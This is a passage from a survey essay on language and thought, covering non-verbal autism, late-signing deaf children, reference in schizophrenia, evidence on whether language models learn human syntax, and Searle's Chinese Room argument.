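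Slušná, Rodríguez and colleagues (2021), in *Relations between language, non-verbal cognition, and conceptualization*, tested 49 school-aged and adult autistic people who were non-verbal or minimally verbal. They measured how much language each person produced and understood, and each person's non-verbal IQ. They also used the ComFor, a test of how people make sense of things like objects and pictures. At the test's symbolic level, people treat one thing as standing for another.

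The participants varied little in how much language they understood, and those who understood more also tended to produce more. Older age went with better language among the younger participants but not among the adults. Non-verbal IQ was almost unrelated to language, and some people with a normal non-verbal IQ otherwise resembled the rest of the group. On the ComFor, 62.2% reached the symbolic level, and scores were related to both verbal and non-verbal abilities.

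A normal non-verbal IQ in someone with almost no language is further evidence that people can solve some problems without grammar, and Hinzen accepts that they can. The ComFor results are harder for him to explain, because letting one thing stand for another looks like a step towards reference. He could answer that a picture of a dog, like the word *dog*, can stand for a kind of thing without making a claim about any particular dog. Neither test directly measures whether people can think in propositions.

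*Brain function in language and associated networks* (Montaña-Valverde, Linke and colleagues, including Hinzen, 2026) compared brain scans of nine non- or minimally verbal autistic children and adolescents with those of eight typically developing ones. Both groups had an average age of twelve and a half. On a test of matching spoken words to pictures, the autistic group performed on average like two-year-olds. One autistic participant had a non-verbal IQ of 85, not far below the general average of 100, but understood about as many words as a typical 15-month-old.

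The researchers measured connectivity at rest, which is how closely activity in different brain areas rises and falls together while a person is resting. In the autistic group, connectivity was weaker among areas that process speech and between the frontal and temporal language areas. It was also weaker in the insula, which helps to direct attention, and the hippocampus, which is important for memory, but not in the visual areas.

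The autistic children were sedated to keep them still, while the other children were awake, so sedation might explain the difference. To check this, the team analysed scans of 15 healthy adults, who were each scanned both awake and under the same drug, propofol. Sedation did not produce the same pattern in the adults, which makes it a less likely explanation. But the children had also inhaled another anaesthetic first, and propofol may affect children and adults differently. The team acknowledges that it can't rule sedation out.

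Montaña-Valverde and colleagues also compared connectivity with the severity of autism in seven of the children. More severe autism was associated with a weaker connection between the left insula and the left anterior temporal lobe (r = −0.95) and a stronger one between two language areas (r = 0.94). If weak connections were responsible for the children's difficulties, both correlations should be negative. However, neither correlation is reliable with only seven children.

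The team sees non-verbal autism as the closest human case to a mind without language, and believes that thought in this condition differs from ordinary thought in more than its lack of words. The scans can't establish that difference, because weak connectivity at rest doesn't show what a child is able to think. The conclusion depends on behavioural tests, and on whether missing language explains their results.

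### Is missing language the cause?

Kissine points out in *Autism, constructionism, and nativism* that language in autism ranges from absent to typical, while difficulties with communication and with other people's perspectives occur across the whole spectrum. These difficulties could be more basic than the language impairment. Children learn language from other people, so a child who rarely attends to others might fail to learn it, and might think differently for the same reason.

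Montaña-Valverde and colleagues compared non-verbal autistic children with typically developing children, so their study can't separate the effects of autism from those of missing language. That would require comparing non-verbal autistic children with autistic children who speak and have a similar non-verbal IQ. They also cite a study that found weak connectivity in autistic children of low general ability who could speak, which suggests that missing language is not the only possible cause of it.

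Hinzen and Wiltschko have a good reply to the idea that low intelligence fully explains why some people have little or no language. Down syndrome is the most common cause of intellectual disability, but researchers have not reported any substantial group of people with Down syndrome who have little or no language. Conversely, some non-verbal autistic people have a normal non-verbal IQ.

Their reply to points like Kissine's is less convincing. They argue that even autistic people who score normally on language tests often tell stories, use pronouns and hold conversations differently from others. But their theory treats turn-taking and responses such as *mhm* as part of grammar. An unusual way of conversing is then a language difference by definition, so nobody could have intact language but impaired communication.

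Causation might also run from cognition to language. *Examining the Transition from Single Words to Phrase Speech*, a 2024 review of research on autistic children, found that non-verbal cognition was the best predictor of whether they would progress from single words to phrases. Slušná and colleagues found that non-verbal IQ and language were almost unrelated, but they studied only people with very little language, and it is hard to find a correlation when everyone scores low on one of the measures. Non-verbal ability could help to determine which children acquire language without explaining the small differences among those who don't.

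Tests may underestimate what non-verbal people can do. *From Sensory Perception to Lexical-Semantic Processing* (2016) notes that a standard test is a social situation in which a child has to cooperate with an examiner. Some tests of general ability also require language. In *Comparison between the socio-educational profiles of children with verbal and non-verbal Autism* (2023), verbal children did better than non-verbal ones on a "cognitive" scale, but most of its tasks required understanding instructions or other language.

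An ability that the tests miss could count for or against Hinzen's theory. A child who can think in propositions but fails the tests would be a counterexample, unless the child also understands far more language than the tests reveal, in which case the child would not be a test of thought without language. *Neurobiology of cognitive abilities in early childhood autism* (2024) reports that some minimally verbal children have intact comprehension, and Montaña-Valverde and colleagues cite a study in which about a quarter understood more than they could say.

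### Deaf children who learn language late

Researchers can study late language without autism in deaf children born to hearing parents. These children may have little access to language for years because they can't hear speech and nobody around them signs. The psychologist Jill de Villiers, who has studied such children, reports in *Finding Signatures of Linguistic Reasoning* (2017) that those with delayed language could not pass even non-verbal false-belief tests until they had the language for talking about false beliefs.

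This is better evidence for Hinzen than the studies of autism, because the children's language was late for a known reason that need not have affected their thinking. If thought about beliefs were independent of language, they should have passed at the usual age. But the result doesn't show that a lack of grammar held them back, because children with little language also miss years of conversation about what people want, know and get wrong. Nor does it show how someone who never acquired language would think, since these children were acquiring it late.

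This is compatible with Fedorenko and colleagues' observation that deaf children with little early language can learn mathematics and reason about causes, because thinking about beliefs may depend on language more than those abilities do. PH passed false-belief tests despite severe aphasia, which is also compatible if language helps people acquire the ability to think about beliefs but they can later use that ability without language.

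Some researchers have concluded from where infants look that children can track false beliefs as early as seven months. This would be hard to explain if grammar were necessary for doing so, and de Villiers finds it puzzling that bright deaf eight-year-olds fail false-belief tests when toddlers in other researchers' studies succeed. But several laboratories have been unable to replicate the infant results.

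De Villiers believes that adults need language for this kind of thought too. To test this, her group asks adults to repeat speech aloud as they hear it, which is supposed to keep their language system busy, while they watch pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair starts to move, and which one moves follows a rule. For example, the picture of a dog bumping a car might always move, and the picture of a car bumping a dog never. Adults who have worked out the rule look at the correct picture before it moves. Adults learned the rule after three or four trials without the repetition task, but had not learned it after 30 trials with the task.

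| What the adults had to distinguish | Did they learn it while repeating speech? |
|---|---|
| Natural things, such as stones and trees, from similar-looking human-made things | Yes |
| The faces of one family from those of another | Yes |
| A dog bumping a car from a car bumping a dog | No |
| A black cat and a white dog from a black dog and a white cat | No |
| Cases where something was so from cases where it was not | No |
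| Events with a natural end point from events without one | No |

The adults succeeded with faces and natural things, so repeating speech did not stop them from learning altogether. Most of the rules they failed to learn require keeping track of how several things are related, which is roughly what Hinzen says grammar does. These rules may also demand more memory or attention, and repeating speech uses up both. S.A. found number rules that depended on order despite his severe aphasia, which is a problem for de Villiers's explanation.

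De Villiers is sympathetic to Hinzen's theory but worries that he has made it untestable. He has written that a thought nobody could express in any language would not be the same kind of thought. So if a non-verbal child passed a false-belief test, he could say that the child must have passed by thinking in some other way. She wants him to specify signs of propositional thinking that researchers can look for without using language as the evidence. In his reply, *What language is* (2017), Hinzen agrees that research so far has not focused on the questions his theory raises.

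### Reference in schizophrenia

Schizophrenia can involve delusions, hallucinations such as hearing voices, and speech so disorganised that listeners can't follow it. Clinicians call this kind of speech formal thought disorder. One patient told researchers that "a conclusion was a French professor". Another said her mother's name was Bill, moved on to "coo", as in the old phrase *bill and coo*, and was soon talking about birds. The words seemed to follow one another by association, without making a point.

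In *The linguistics of schizophrenia*, Hinzen and Rosselló (2015) argue that patients with the disorder are losing the organisation that grammar normally gives to thought. They predict that patients will have more trouble with forms of reference that require more grammar, such as *the dog* and *this dog*, than with *a dog*. If thought went wrong independently of language, we might instead expect patients to express strange ideas while still making clear whom and what they were talking about.

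In *Deficits in nominal reference identify thought disordered speech*, Sevilla, Rosselló and colleagues (2018) asked people to tell a story and found that problems in referring with noun phrases distinguished thought-disordered speech. Zimmerer, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Deictic and Propositional Meaning*, suggest that reference could also help clinicians assess people's risk of schizophrenia and choose treatments.

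Clinicians diagnose formal thought disorder from speech, so we should expect people who have it to speak abnormally. The prediction about *the dog* and *a dog* is more informative, but something other than grammar could explain such a difference. *The dog* works only if the hearer can tell which dog the speaker means, so a speaker who loses track of the conversation, or of what the hearer knows, will have more trouble with it than with *a dog*, even with perfect grammar.

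van der Zande, van Cranenburgh and Tsiwah (2026), in *From thought to language*, defend the more common view that schizophrenia mainly disturbs thought and only partly shows in language. They compared the speech of 27 people with schizophrenia spectrum disorders and 34 with Wernicke's aphasia, in which people speak fluently but often make little sense. Each group had an equally large healthy comparison group. The participants answered open-ended questions or described pictures.

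A computer program measured features of transcripts from people with Wernicke's aphasia, people with schizophrenia and healthy people. The features included sentence length, the frequency of pronouns and other types of word, and how similar neighbouring words and sentences were in meaning. Machine learning models then used these features to predict which group each person belonged to. They were better at distinguishing people with Wernicke's aphasia from healthy people than at distinguishing people with schizophrenia from healthy people. The researchers conclude that Wernicke's aphasia is primarily a disorder of language and schizophrenia is not.

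This is only weak evidence against Hinzen. The program could count how often someone said *he*, but couldn't check whether a listener could tell who *he* was. Many of the patients also had little thought disorder. The schizophrenia group averaged 1.1 on a rating scale on which the most affected patients scored 3. A better test would compare patients with and without severe thought disorder, and check whether listeners can identify what each phrase refers to.

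### Delusions and inserted thoughts

Delusions are harder to explain linguistically, because *I am Jesus* is a grammatical sentence. The psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler, who introduced the term "schizophrenia", thought that in such cases the language is normal but what it expresses is not. Hinzen and Rosselló deny that this is possible. On their account, the patient uses *Jesus* correctly to refer to Jesus, but no longer uses *I* in the normal way. A woman who learns that she was switched at birth may have to give up many beliefs about herself, but she doesn't doubt that she is herself. The patient, by contrast, has made being Jesus essential to who *I* refers to, so that not being Jesus would mean not existing.

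They support this by pointing to the typical form of delusions. *I am Jesus* is a likely delusion, while *Napoleon is Hitler*, *I will be Jesus* and *I think I am Jesus* are not. Typical delusions combine the first person with a description, usually in the present tense and in a sentence that is not part of a larger one.

*Can delusions be understood linguistically?* (Hinzen, Rosselló and McKenna, 2016) itself includes delusions that don't have the form that is supposed to explain them. The common delusion that the world is about to end doesn't mention the patient. Another common one, that one's partner is unfaithful, is true of some partners. The mathematician John Nash's belief that aliens would soon make him emperor of Antarctica is about the future. Grammar might still matter to some delusions.

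The 2016 paper has a separate explanation for why patients are so certain of their delusions. Most people can put a claim inside another sentence, as in *I think that the neighbours are following me*. This lets them treat the claim as a belief that might be wrong and needs reasons. Hinzen, Rosselló and McKenna propose that people with delusions have lost this ability, so the claim seems true to them.

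They criticise two rival theories for lacking evidence that specifically concerns delusions. The first is that delusions arise because patients misunderstand other people's intentions, and the second is that they arise because patients jump to conclusions. In experiments on the second theory, participants see beads drawn from one of two jars, one containing mostly black beads and the other mostly white, and decide which jar they came from. People with schizophrenia decide after seeing fewer beads than other participants do. They also do worse on tests of understanding other minds. But most studies find no connection between either tendency and how severe a patient's delusions are.

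The linguistic theory should have to pass the same test. If embedding matters, patients with delusions should have more trouble with embedded clauses than patients with schizophrenia but no delusions. The difficulty would also have to be selective, because someone may be certain of a delusion and still say *my sister thinks it will rain* without trouble.

Some people with schizophrenia feel that thoughts in their mind belong to someone else, which psychiatrists call thought insertion. Hinzen and Rosselló attribute this to a breakdown in the deictic frame of speaker, hearer and topic. They hold that an ordinary thought has a silent *I think that* in front of it, and that if the system of grammatical Person fails, the thought remains but no longer seems to be the patient's own.

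They explain voices in a similar way. A man who would normally think *I am weak* may instead hear a voice say *he is weak*. Both *I* and *he* refer to him, but he doesn't recognise the thought as his. They note that voices mostly address the patient as *you* or refer to the patient as *he* or *she*, and often give commands.

One difficulty is that patients can describe these experiences in complex, correct sentences. Someone who says "I often feel that it is not I who is thinking" uses the first person properly and puts one clause inside another. Hinzen and Rosselló answer that the patient's language failed during the experience but works again by the time of the report. This is possible, but hard to check. The report would also make sense if the disturbance affected a sense of self that exists before language, like the one Tangeten attributes to babies, and the patient used intact grammar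 to describe the disturbance accurately.

De Villiers suggests testing patients with stories that researchers already use with children. Some test whether a child realises that Lois can believe something about Superman without believing it about Clark Kent, and others test whether the child understands what a pronoun inside an embedded clause refers to. Both depend heavily on grammar, so Hinzen's theory predicts that patients will find them especially difficult. De Villiers warns that patients might also fail because of other effects of their illness. Researchers would therefore need control questions that are equally demanding but depend less on grammar.

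## Do language models learn human syntax?

Unlike the patients and children in these studies, who have trouble with language, the best language models write long, coherent and almost entirely grammatical text. But a model could produce grammatical sentences without keeping track of their structure, perhaps by reusing patterns from its training. It could also track structure without having the same syntax as people, or without learning it as children do. There is overwhelming evidence that leading models write grammatically, at least in English, and good evidence that language models track some grammatical structure internally. There is much less evidence that they learn human syntax the way humans do.

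### Comparing pairs of sentences

Fluent text is weak evidence of grammatical knowledge, because a model may avoid constructions that it handles badly. Researchers therefore choose the construction themselves and compare two nearly identical sentences, one of which is ungrammatical. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) gives the example *The dogs in my bedroom are asleep*. The verb has to agree with *dogs*, although the nearest noun is *bedroom*. A model that relied on the nearest noun would favour *The dogs in my bedroom is asleep*.

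To test a model, researchers give it *The dogs in my bedroom* and look up the probability of each possible next word. Suppose *are* has a probability of 0.20 and *is* has a probability of 0.01. The model passes because *are* is more probable. Researchers often convert these probabilities into surprisal, −log p, which is also the penalty for each prediction in training. Using base-2 logarithms, the surprisal of *are* is about 2.3 bits and that of *is* is about 6.6 bits. Adding up the surprisals of all the words in a sentence gives a score for the whole sentence. A model that guessed would pass on half of the pairs.

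The best-known English collection of such pairs, BLiMP, has 67 sets, each testing a particular construction. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) examined 25 openly available models with 14 million to 14 billion weights, all of which scored above chance on BLiMP. Researchers can't test many commercial models this way because outsiders don't have access to the models' probabilities.

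Critics such as the linguist Roni Katzir object that the test confuses what is grammatical with what is likely. Chomsky illustrated the difference in 1957 with *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously*, which is grammatical but unexpected. Comparing similar sentences reduces the problem, because both sentences about the dogs are similarly plausible. But the problem remains, because ungrammatical sentences are also rare in the text that models learn from. Katzir found cases in which a model favoured a likely but ungrammatical continuation over a grammatical one.

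### Asking a model for its judgment

Another method is to ask a chatbot whether a sentence is grammatical. In 2023 Vittoria Dentella and colleagues did this with two versions of GPT-3 and the original ChatGPT, and reported low accuracy, unstable answers and a tendency to say yes. Jennifer Hu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the probabilities the models assigned to the same kinds of sentences agreed well with human judgments.

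Both findings can be right, because judging a sentence is a different task from predicting its words. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) gives an example with *ever*, which has restrictions like those on *anybody*. *Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes* is grammatical, but *A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes* is not, because *only* no longer applies to *ever*. A Claude Sonnet model judged both sentences grammatical after comparing its paraphrases of them, which had lost the detail that makes the second ungrammatical.

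People can also speak grammatically without being able to explain the rules. But Dentella and colleagues asked only for yes-or-no judgments, which native speakers usually find easy. The results therefore show a real difference between people and those three models, though the models may still have had some grammatical knowledge.

In early 2025 Elliot Murphy and colleagues, including Dentella, reported that OpenAI's o3-mini-high failed several tests of sentence structure. In one prompt, they asked whether *Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts* is grammatical if *glart* can refer to a group of aliens or to the action of pleasing. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), both professional linguists, say in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that they weren't sure how to answer this. They tried it on newer versions of ChatGPT and Claude and considered both answers excellent. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer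 that Murphy and colleagues had intended, and added that the answer might change if *glart* behaved like the verb *like* instead of *please*.

Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge that one prompt is not a systematic test and that they picked an extreme example. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) found that models trained to reason step by step could still go wrong on sentences with several nested clauses. In one sentence, the verb that went with *bicycle* was *orbited*, but Gemini answered *cycled around* because it made more sense. On another item, DeepSeek reached the right answer after 3,498 tokens of circular reasoning, and Claude needed 601. The failures that Dentella and Murphy reported are poor evidence about what newer models can do, but newer models still made such errors in late 2025.

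### Looking for structure inside a network

As a model reads a sentence, each layer of its network produces long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. Researchers can look for grammatical information in these numbers with a probe, a simple classifier fitted to examples. Li and Kim averaged the lists for grammatical sentences, then subtracted the average for ungrammatical ones to get a direction, θ. For a new sentence, they subtract the overall average from its list to get x. The probe classifies the sentence as grammatical if θ·x is greater than zero.

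Li and Kim fitted this probe to examples from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on the 67 sets in BLiMP. It succeeded on 13% of the sets for the smallest model and 94% for a model with 14 billion weights. To succeed, the probe only had to do reliably better, by at least 5%, than one fitted to randomly labelled sentences, which is a fairly low standard. Still, it detected kinds of violation it had not been fitted to. In another experiment, probes could detect a violation at the word that made the sentence ungrammatical, but not at the word before.

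Li and Kim also addressed the objection that their probes detect probability rather than grammaticality. They fitted a probe to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, which should have ruined its accuracy if the objection were right. But average accuracy fell by no more than 3.2 percentage points for any model.

A network could distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones without representing how phrases fit inside other phrases. Some of the evidence on whether networks represent phrases comes from artificial grammars, whose structure researchers know exactly. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) cites work on transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, trained on strings from such a grammar. Probes recovered the grammar's phrase categories from the transformers,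 although the training strings did not label those categories.

How models extend what they have learned provides other evidence. To turn *The dog that can bark can swim* into a question, English speakers move the second *can*, which belongs to the main clause: *Can the dog that can bark swim?* A model that learned to move the first *can* would produce *Can the dog that bark can swim?* Futrell and Mahowald describe a 2018 study in which an older type of network learned the wrong rule from data that fit both rules. In a 2025 study, networks learned the structural rule from the same data when given a more realistic training objective. Training on strings can therefore lead to a rule about structure, but whether it does depends on the network and its training objective.

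A network can contain information that it doesn't use. To test whether it uses the information, researchers can change the network's inner states and see whether its predictions change. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, trained models on a version of English in which a separate marker shows whether a verb is singular or plural. The marker should be S after *The dog clean* and P after *The dogs clean*. The researchers ran a model on a singular sentence but replaced one of its inner states with the corresponding state from the plural version. If the model then predicted P, that state must have carried the information about number.

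In the lower layers, the swap worked at the position of the subject. From about the third layer on, it worked at the last position before the marker, because the model had moved the information to where it was needed. This is strong evidence that the network used grammatical number. But the subject in these sentences was right beside the verb, so the experiment couldn't show whether the network found the subject by sentence structure or by its distance from the verb.

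Futrell and Mahowald conclude from many such studies that models represent the kinds of structure that linguists posit. They add that these representations can be wrong and don't always generalise as people's do. No such study has found Merge in a model, and a network might track phrases in a quite different way.

### Impossible languages

If models have human syntax, we might expect them to share people's limits in learning languages. In 2023 Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull claimed in the *New York Times* that language models learn humanly impossible languages as easily as humanly possible ones. An impossible language is one that children could not acquire in the normal way, for instance because its rules depend on counting words.

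Raising a child on such a language would be unethical, so the evidence about people is indirect. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) describes brain-imaging research by Andrea Moro and colleagues, who taught adults some rules based on structure and others based on word position. Moro holds that part of Broca's area responded differently to the two kinds of rule. But Futrell and Mahowald point out that adults in one of these studies learned the impossible rules about as quickly and accurately as the real ones. Adults can evidently learn the impossible rules by some means.

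Kallini and colleagues made their impossible languages by altering English text. The examples below treat each word as one token:

| Language | How to make it | What happens to *He cleans his very messy room* |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | Put each sentence in a new random order | *messy his room he very cleans* |
| Fixed shuffle | Use one arbitrary order for all sentences of the same length | *very he room cleans his messy*, with the same reordering for every six-word sentence |
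| Even-odd | Take every other word, then the remaining words | *he his messy cleans very room* |
| Partial reversal | Insert a marker, R, at a random point and reverse everything after it | *he cleans his R room messy very* |
| Word hop | Put the verb's number marker four words after the verb | *he clean his very messy room S* |

They trained a separate copy of GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, on each language and on matching versions of ordinary English. They measured learning by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between at each point, so lower is better. The random shuffle was hardest to learn, followed by the fixed shuffles. The reversed and hopping languages were only slightly harder than their English equivalents. In a more specific test, GPT-2 predicted the number marker best when it came directly after the verb, but it also learned to expect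 the marker four words later.

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argue that these results support Chomsky. The random shuffle has no word order to learn, and a fixed shuffle amounts to a different arbitrary language for each sentence length, so any learner would struggle. They think the important result is that GPT-2 learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English. Futrell and Mahowald reply that every impossible language in the study was harder than English. Both descriptions are accurate, but a small difference in difficulty is much weaker than the categorical limit that Chomsky attributes to children.

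#### Other languages

Later studies conflict on whether the finding extends beyond English. *Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-2 on 12 languages. Each was easier for the model than its altered versions throughout training, except that Italian was no easier than Italian with every two tokens swapped. But ordinary Russian, Turkish and Arabic were harder than English shuffled within groups of three tokens. We should not expect every real language to be easier than every impossible one, because languages also differ in ways unrelated to whether they are possible.

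Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, compared nine languages with six altered versions of each. The real language was easier to learn in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what we would expect by chance (p = 0.89). Results varied by type of alteration. The real language was easier in eight of nine comparisons with versions that swapped neighbouring tokens, but in only two of nine with full reversals. It was also easier in only two of nine when the alteration swapped the first and third tokens, which leaves most of a long sentence intact.

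Ziv and colleagues split text into tokens differently from the earlier studies and used different training settings. They acknowledge that these choices could have affected the result, but argue that a real bias towards human languages should not depend on them. This is a good reason not to treat small differences in perplexity as evidence of human-like learning.

#### Larger models

GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, repeated the comparison with larger models. The figures show how much higher perplexity was on the impossible language than on its ordinary equivalent:

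| Language | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen 2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 84% | 92% | 34% | 39% |
| Fixed shuffle | 58% | 37% | 22% | 17% |
| Even-odd | 30% | 15% | 13% | 10% |
| Partial reversal | 10% | 7% | 6% | 3% |
| Word hop | 33% | 13% | 2% | 1% |

Wherever there was a rule to learn, the gap was smaller in the newer models. Jia and colleagues attribute this to size, and argue that large models can understand meaning despite strange syntax. But the smallest Qwen model had smaller gaps than a Llama model six times its size, so something besides size matters. The Llama and Qwen models had also learned from enormous amounts of ordinary text before the experiment. They may have learned to unscramble English, which is easier than learning a scrambled language from scratch. The study is good evidence that current models can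 adapt to impossible languages, but not that they would learn one as readily as they learn a first language.

#### What makes a language hard for a model?

Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 is biased towards information locality, the tendency for words that help predict each other to be close together. Human languages have this property, perhaps because people's memory is limited. McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, tested the idea with artificial languages made by interleaving several simple sequences, taking one symbol from each in turn. The nearest few symbols in these languages don't help predict the next one. GPT-2 took longer to learn them, and longer still when the useful symbols were further away, but it eventually did almost as well as possible on all of them.

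So this bias affects how fast GPT-2 learns but not what it can learn. That could still matter for comparisons with children, who have to learn from limited input. But locality isn't the same as structure dependence. The linguist Tim Hunter objects that the languages in the 2024 study don't test whether models favour rules based on phrases over rules based on word order, the contrast in Chomsky's examples. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025), Evelina Leivada and colleagues call the study's ranking of impossible languages arbitrary.

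In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, Kallini and Potts (2025) welcome Hunter's proposals for better comparisons. They want researchers to build models that separate possible from impossible languages more sharply, for instance by limiting the models' nearly perfect memory for earlier words, and to see what they can learn about people from these changes. This plan is reasonable, but adopting it means giving up the idea that existing models already have human limits.

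### Do models matter to linguistics?

Bolhuis, Moro, Crain and Fong (2025) argue in *Large language models are not about natural language* that language models don't learn human syntax. Like Chomsky, they treat speech and writing as only the outward form of an inner system that builds thoughts. They group language models with the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov's 1913 analysis of vowels and consonants in Pushkin's poetry, not with theories of grammar, because the models calculate probabilities over that outward form.

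Futrell and Mahowald call this the "String Statistics Strawman". They reply that a system that learns from strings can represent more than strings, just as children learn from sounds but come to know about more than sounds. A system can also use both probability and structure, as do the grammars linguists have long used that build nested phrases and assign each one a probability. This reply is convincing, because we can't tell from the form of the training data alone whether a network has learned structure. We have to study the network itself.

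Bolhuis and colleagues make a stronger case about learning. Children can build structures for which they have heard no relevant examples. They also go through stages in which they use constructions that the adults around them don't, and nothing similar seems to happen in models. Models usually need far more words than any child hears, although Yang and colleagues used 10 million words of English, which is comparable to a child's first two to five years of input.

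Bolhuis and colleagues also contrast the roughly 20 watts that a brain uses with the 70 megawatts that one data centre reportedly needs. This comparison is less relevant to linguistics. Futrell and Mahowald estimate that training a small research model at home uses about 36 cents' worth of electricity.

The argument about children's input is the main reason for believing in innate grammar. *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (2026) explains that a general-purpose learner would count against it if the learner came to favour the patterns of human language with no built-in bias towards them. Language models come closer to this than any earlier system. But a model that needs thousands of times more text than a child can't show that a child could manage without innate grammar.

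Researchers can also try giving a model something like an innate grammar. Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026), in *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*, briefly trained a model on strings that encode the results of Merge, movement and agreement but contain no words, then trained it on ordinary English. The model needed 29% fewer training steps to reach the same level of prediction, and became more resistant to learning reversed English.

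Preliminary training on matching brackets that could cross one another saved just as many steps, so this result doesn't specifically support Chomsky. The special training also didn't improve the model's score on BLiMP, which was 75.5% with it and 75.8% without it. Some experience with structure evidently helps a model learn faster, but it need not be the structure that minimalists describe.

Futrell and Mahowald consider linguistic theories the best available account of what speakers know, and do not think that language models can replace them. They see models as systems that researchers can take apart and experiment on in ways that would be impossible with a person. Gary Lupyan goes further in *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) and objects to judging models by how well they conform to one theory of language. He is right that failing to match minimalist syntax doesn't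 show that a model lacks grammar. But Bolhuis and colleagues want to explain the human capacity, and for that purpose it matters whether a model works as people do.

### The creative use of language

Vincent Carchidi, who writes about AI and cognitive science, bases a different objection on what Chomsky calls the creative aspect of language use. People can say indefinitely many new things. Their situation doesn't force them to say anything in particular, but what they say usually fits the situation and makes sense to others. Someone looking at a painting might praise it, ask about lunch or say nothing. Carchidi argues that language models lack this freedom because their output depends on their input and the procedure they follow.

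Models produce new sentences that fit the situation, so the disagreement is about whether they do so freely. Developers usually have a model choose its words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. This randomness doesn't answer Chomsky's objection, because he counts speech as free only if it is neither random nor caused by the situation. However, it is hard to think of an experiment that would show that a person's remark was neither caused nor random. Chomsky has long treated this aspect of language as a mystery.

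Futrell and Mahowald are more optimistic. They expect AI agents, which pursue goals and can take in images and other information about their surroundings, to make it easier to study how speakers choose what to say. Such research may explain why a remark is appropriate, but it would not answer Carchidi's point about freedom. In any case, his argument is about how people use grammar, not what grammar is, so a machine could have exactly our syntax and still speak only when prompted.

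### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald and colleagues, who include Fedorenko, distinguish formal competence, which is getting the form of a language right, from functional competence, which is using language in the world. Formal competence includes making *are* agree with *dogs*, and also knowing oddities such as *a beautiful five days in New York*, which is fine although *a days* is not. Functional competence also requires reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. They base the distinction on the same brain-imaging and aphasia research that Fedorenko uses to separate language from thought.

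They use the distinction between formal and functional competence to correct two mistaken assumptions, that a system that writes well must also think well and that a system that reasons badly can't have learned language. When asked about the meaning of life, GPT-2 wrote that "everything about being with people is tied to those characteristics", which is grammatical but hardly means anything. In 2024 they judged that leading models were close to human level in the form of English but inconsistent in using it. They concluded that predicting words was enough for formal competence but not necessarily for functional competence, which often needed further training or separate tools.

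The first half of this verdict has held up well for English, though Futrell and Mahowald accept that models do worse in some other languages, such as Icelandic. The second half no longer describes the best models, which have become far better at reasoning. But much of that improvement came from the kinds of additional training that Mahowald and colleagues thought would be necessary, such as reinforcement learning, so it fits their explanation.

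Mahowald and colleagues also suggested that a model that used language as people do might need separate mechanisms for form and for thought. The evidence that current models separate the two is mixed. Gemini's mistake about the bicycle suggests that a model's knowledge of what is plausible can interfere with its handling of sentence structure. Li and Kim tested whether probes for grammaticality also responded to other properties, such as whether a sentence was plausible or true. The probes succeeded in about 11% of these cases, compared with 56% on grammar. In these models, grammar seems to be partly separate from knowledge of the world, but not as cleanly as Mahowald and colleagues believe it is in the brain.

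## Can a system understand language from its form alone?

A model with all the formal competence that Mahowald and colleagues describe might still understand nothing that it writes. Whether it does depends partly on what we mean by "understand", which covers at least three abilities:

| Sense of "understand" | What it would take with the word *coconut* |
|---|---|
| Responding correctly | Giving useful advice to someone who asks how to open one |
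| Grasping how meanings relate | Knowing that coconuts are fruit, that they grow on palms and that no coconut is a mango |
| Knowing what words are about | Connecting the word with actual coconuts, for instance by picking one out of a pile of fruit |

A person can have one of these abilities without another. A tourist reading from a Hungarian phrasebook can respond correctly without knowing what any single word means. Someone who has only read about dunnocks may know that they are small brown birds but fail to recognise one in the garden. The best-known arguments that form is not enough mainly concern what words refer to, while most of the evidence on the other side concerns correct responses and relations between meanings.

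### The Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *The Chinese Room*, imagines himself in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read. He also has rules in English for matching the symbols in one batch with those in another. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols, and he follows the rules and passes symbols back. Unknown to him, the people outside are asking questions, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. The argument runs roughly as follows:

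1. A computer running a program manipulates symbols according to their shapes.
2. The man in the room does the same, and he answers as well as a native speaker.
3. The man doesn't understand Chinese.
4. If he doesn't understand Chinese by running the program, nothing else does either.
5. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

Searle grants that the room responds correctly, so he is denying that it understands in some further sense. The argument depends on premise 4. According to the systems reply, the man is only one component, and the whole system of man, rules and stored symbols understands Chinese even if he doesn't. Similarly, no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

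This answer is weaker than it looks, because the man can report only what he himself understands, and nobody making the reply claimed that he would understand Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* identifies Searle's wider target as functionalism, the view that a state's causal role, not its material, makes it a mental state. Functionalists have no reason to accept premise 4, because they think any system with the right causal organisation understands, whatever its parts are like.

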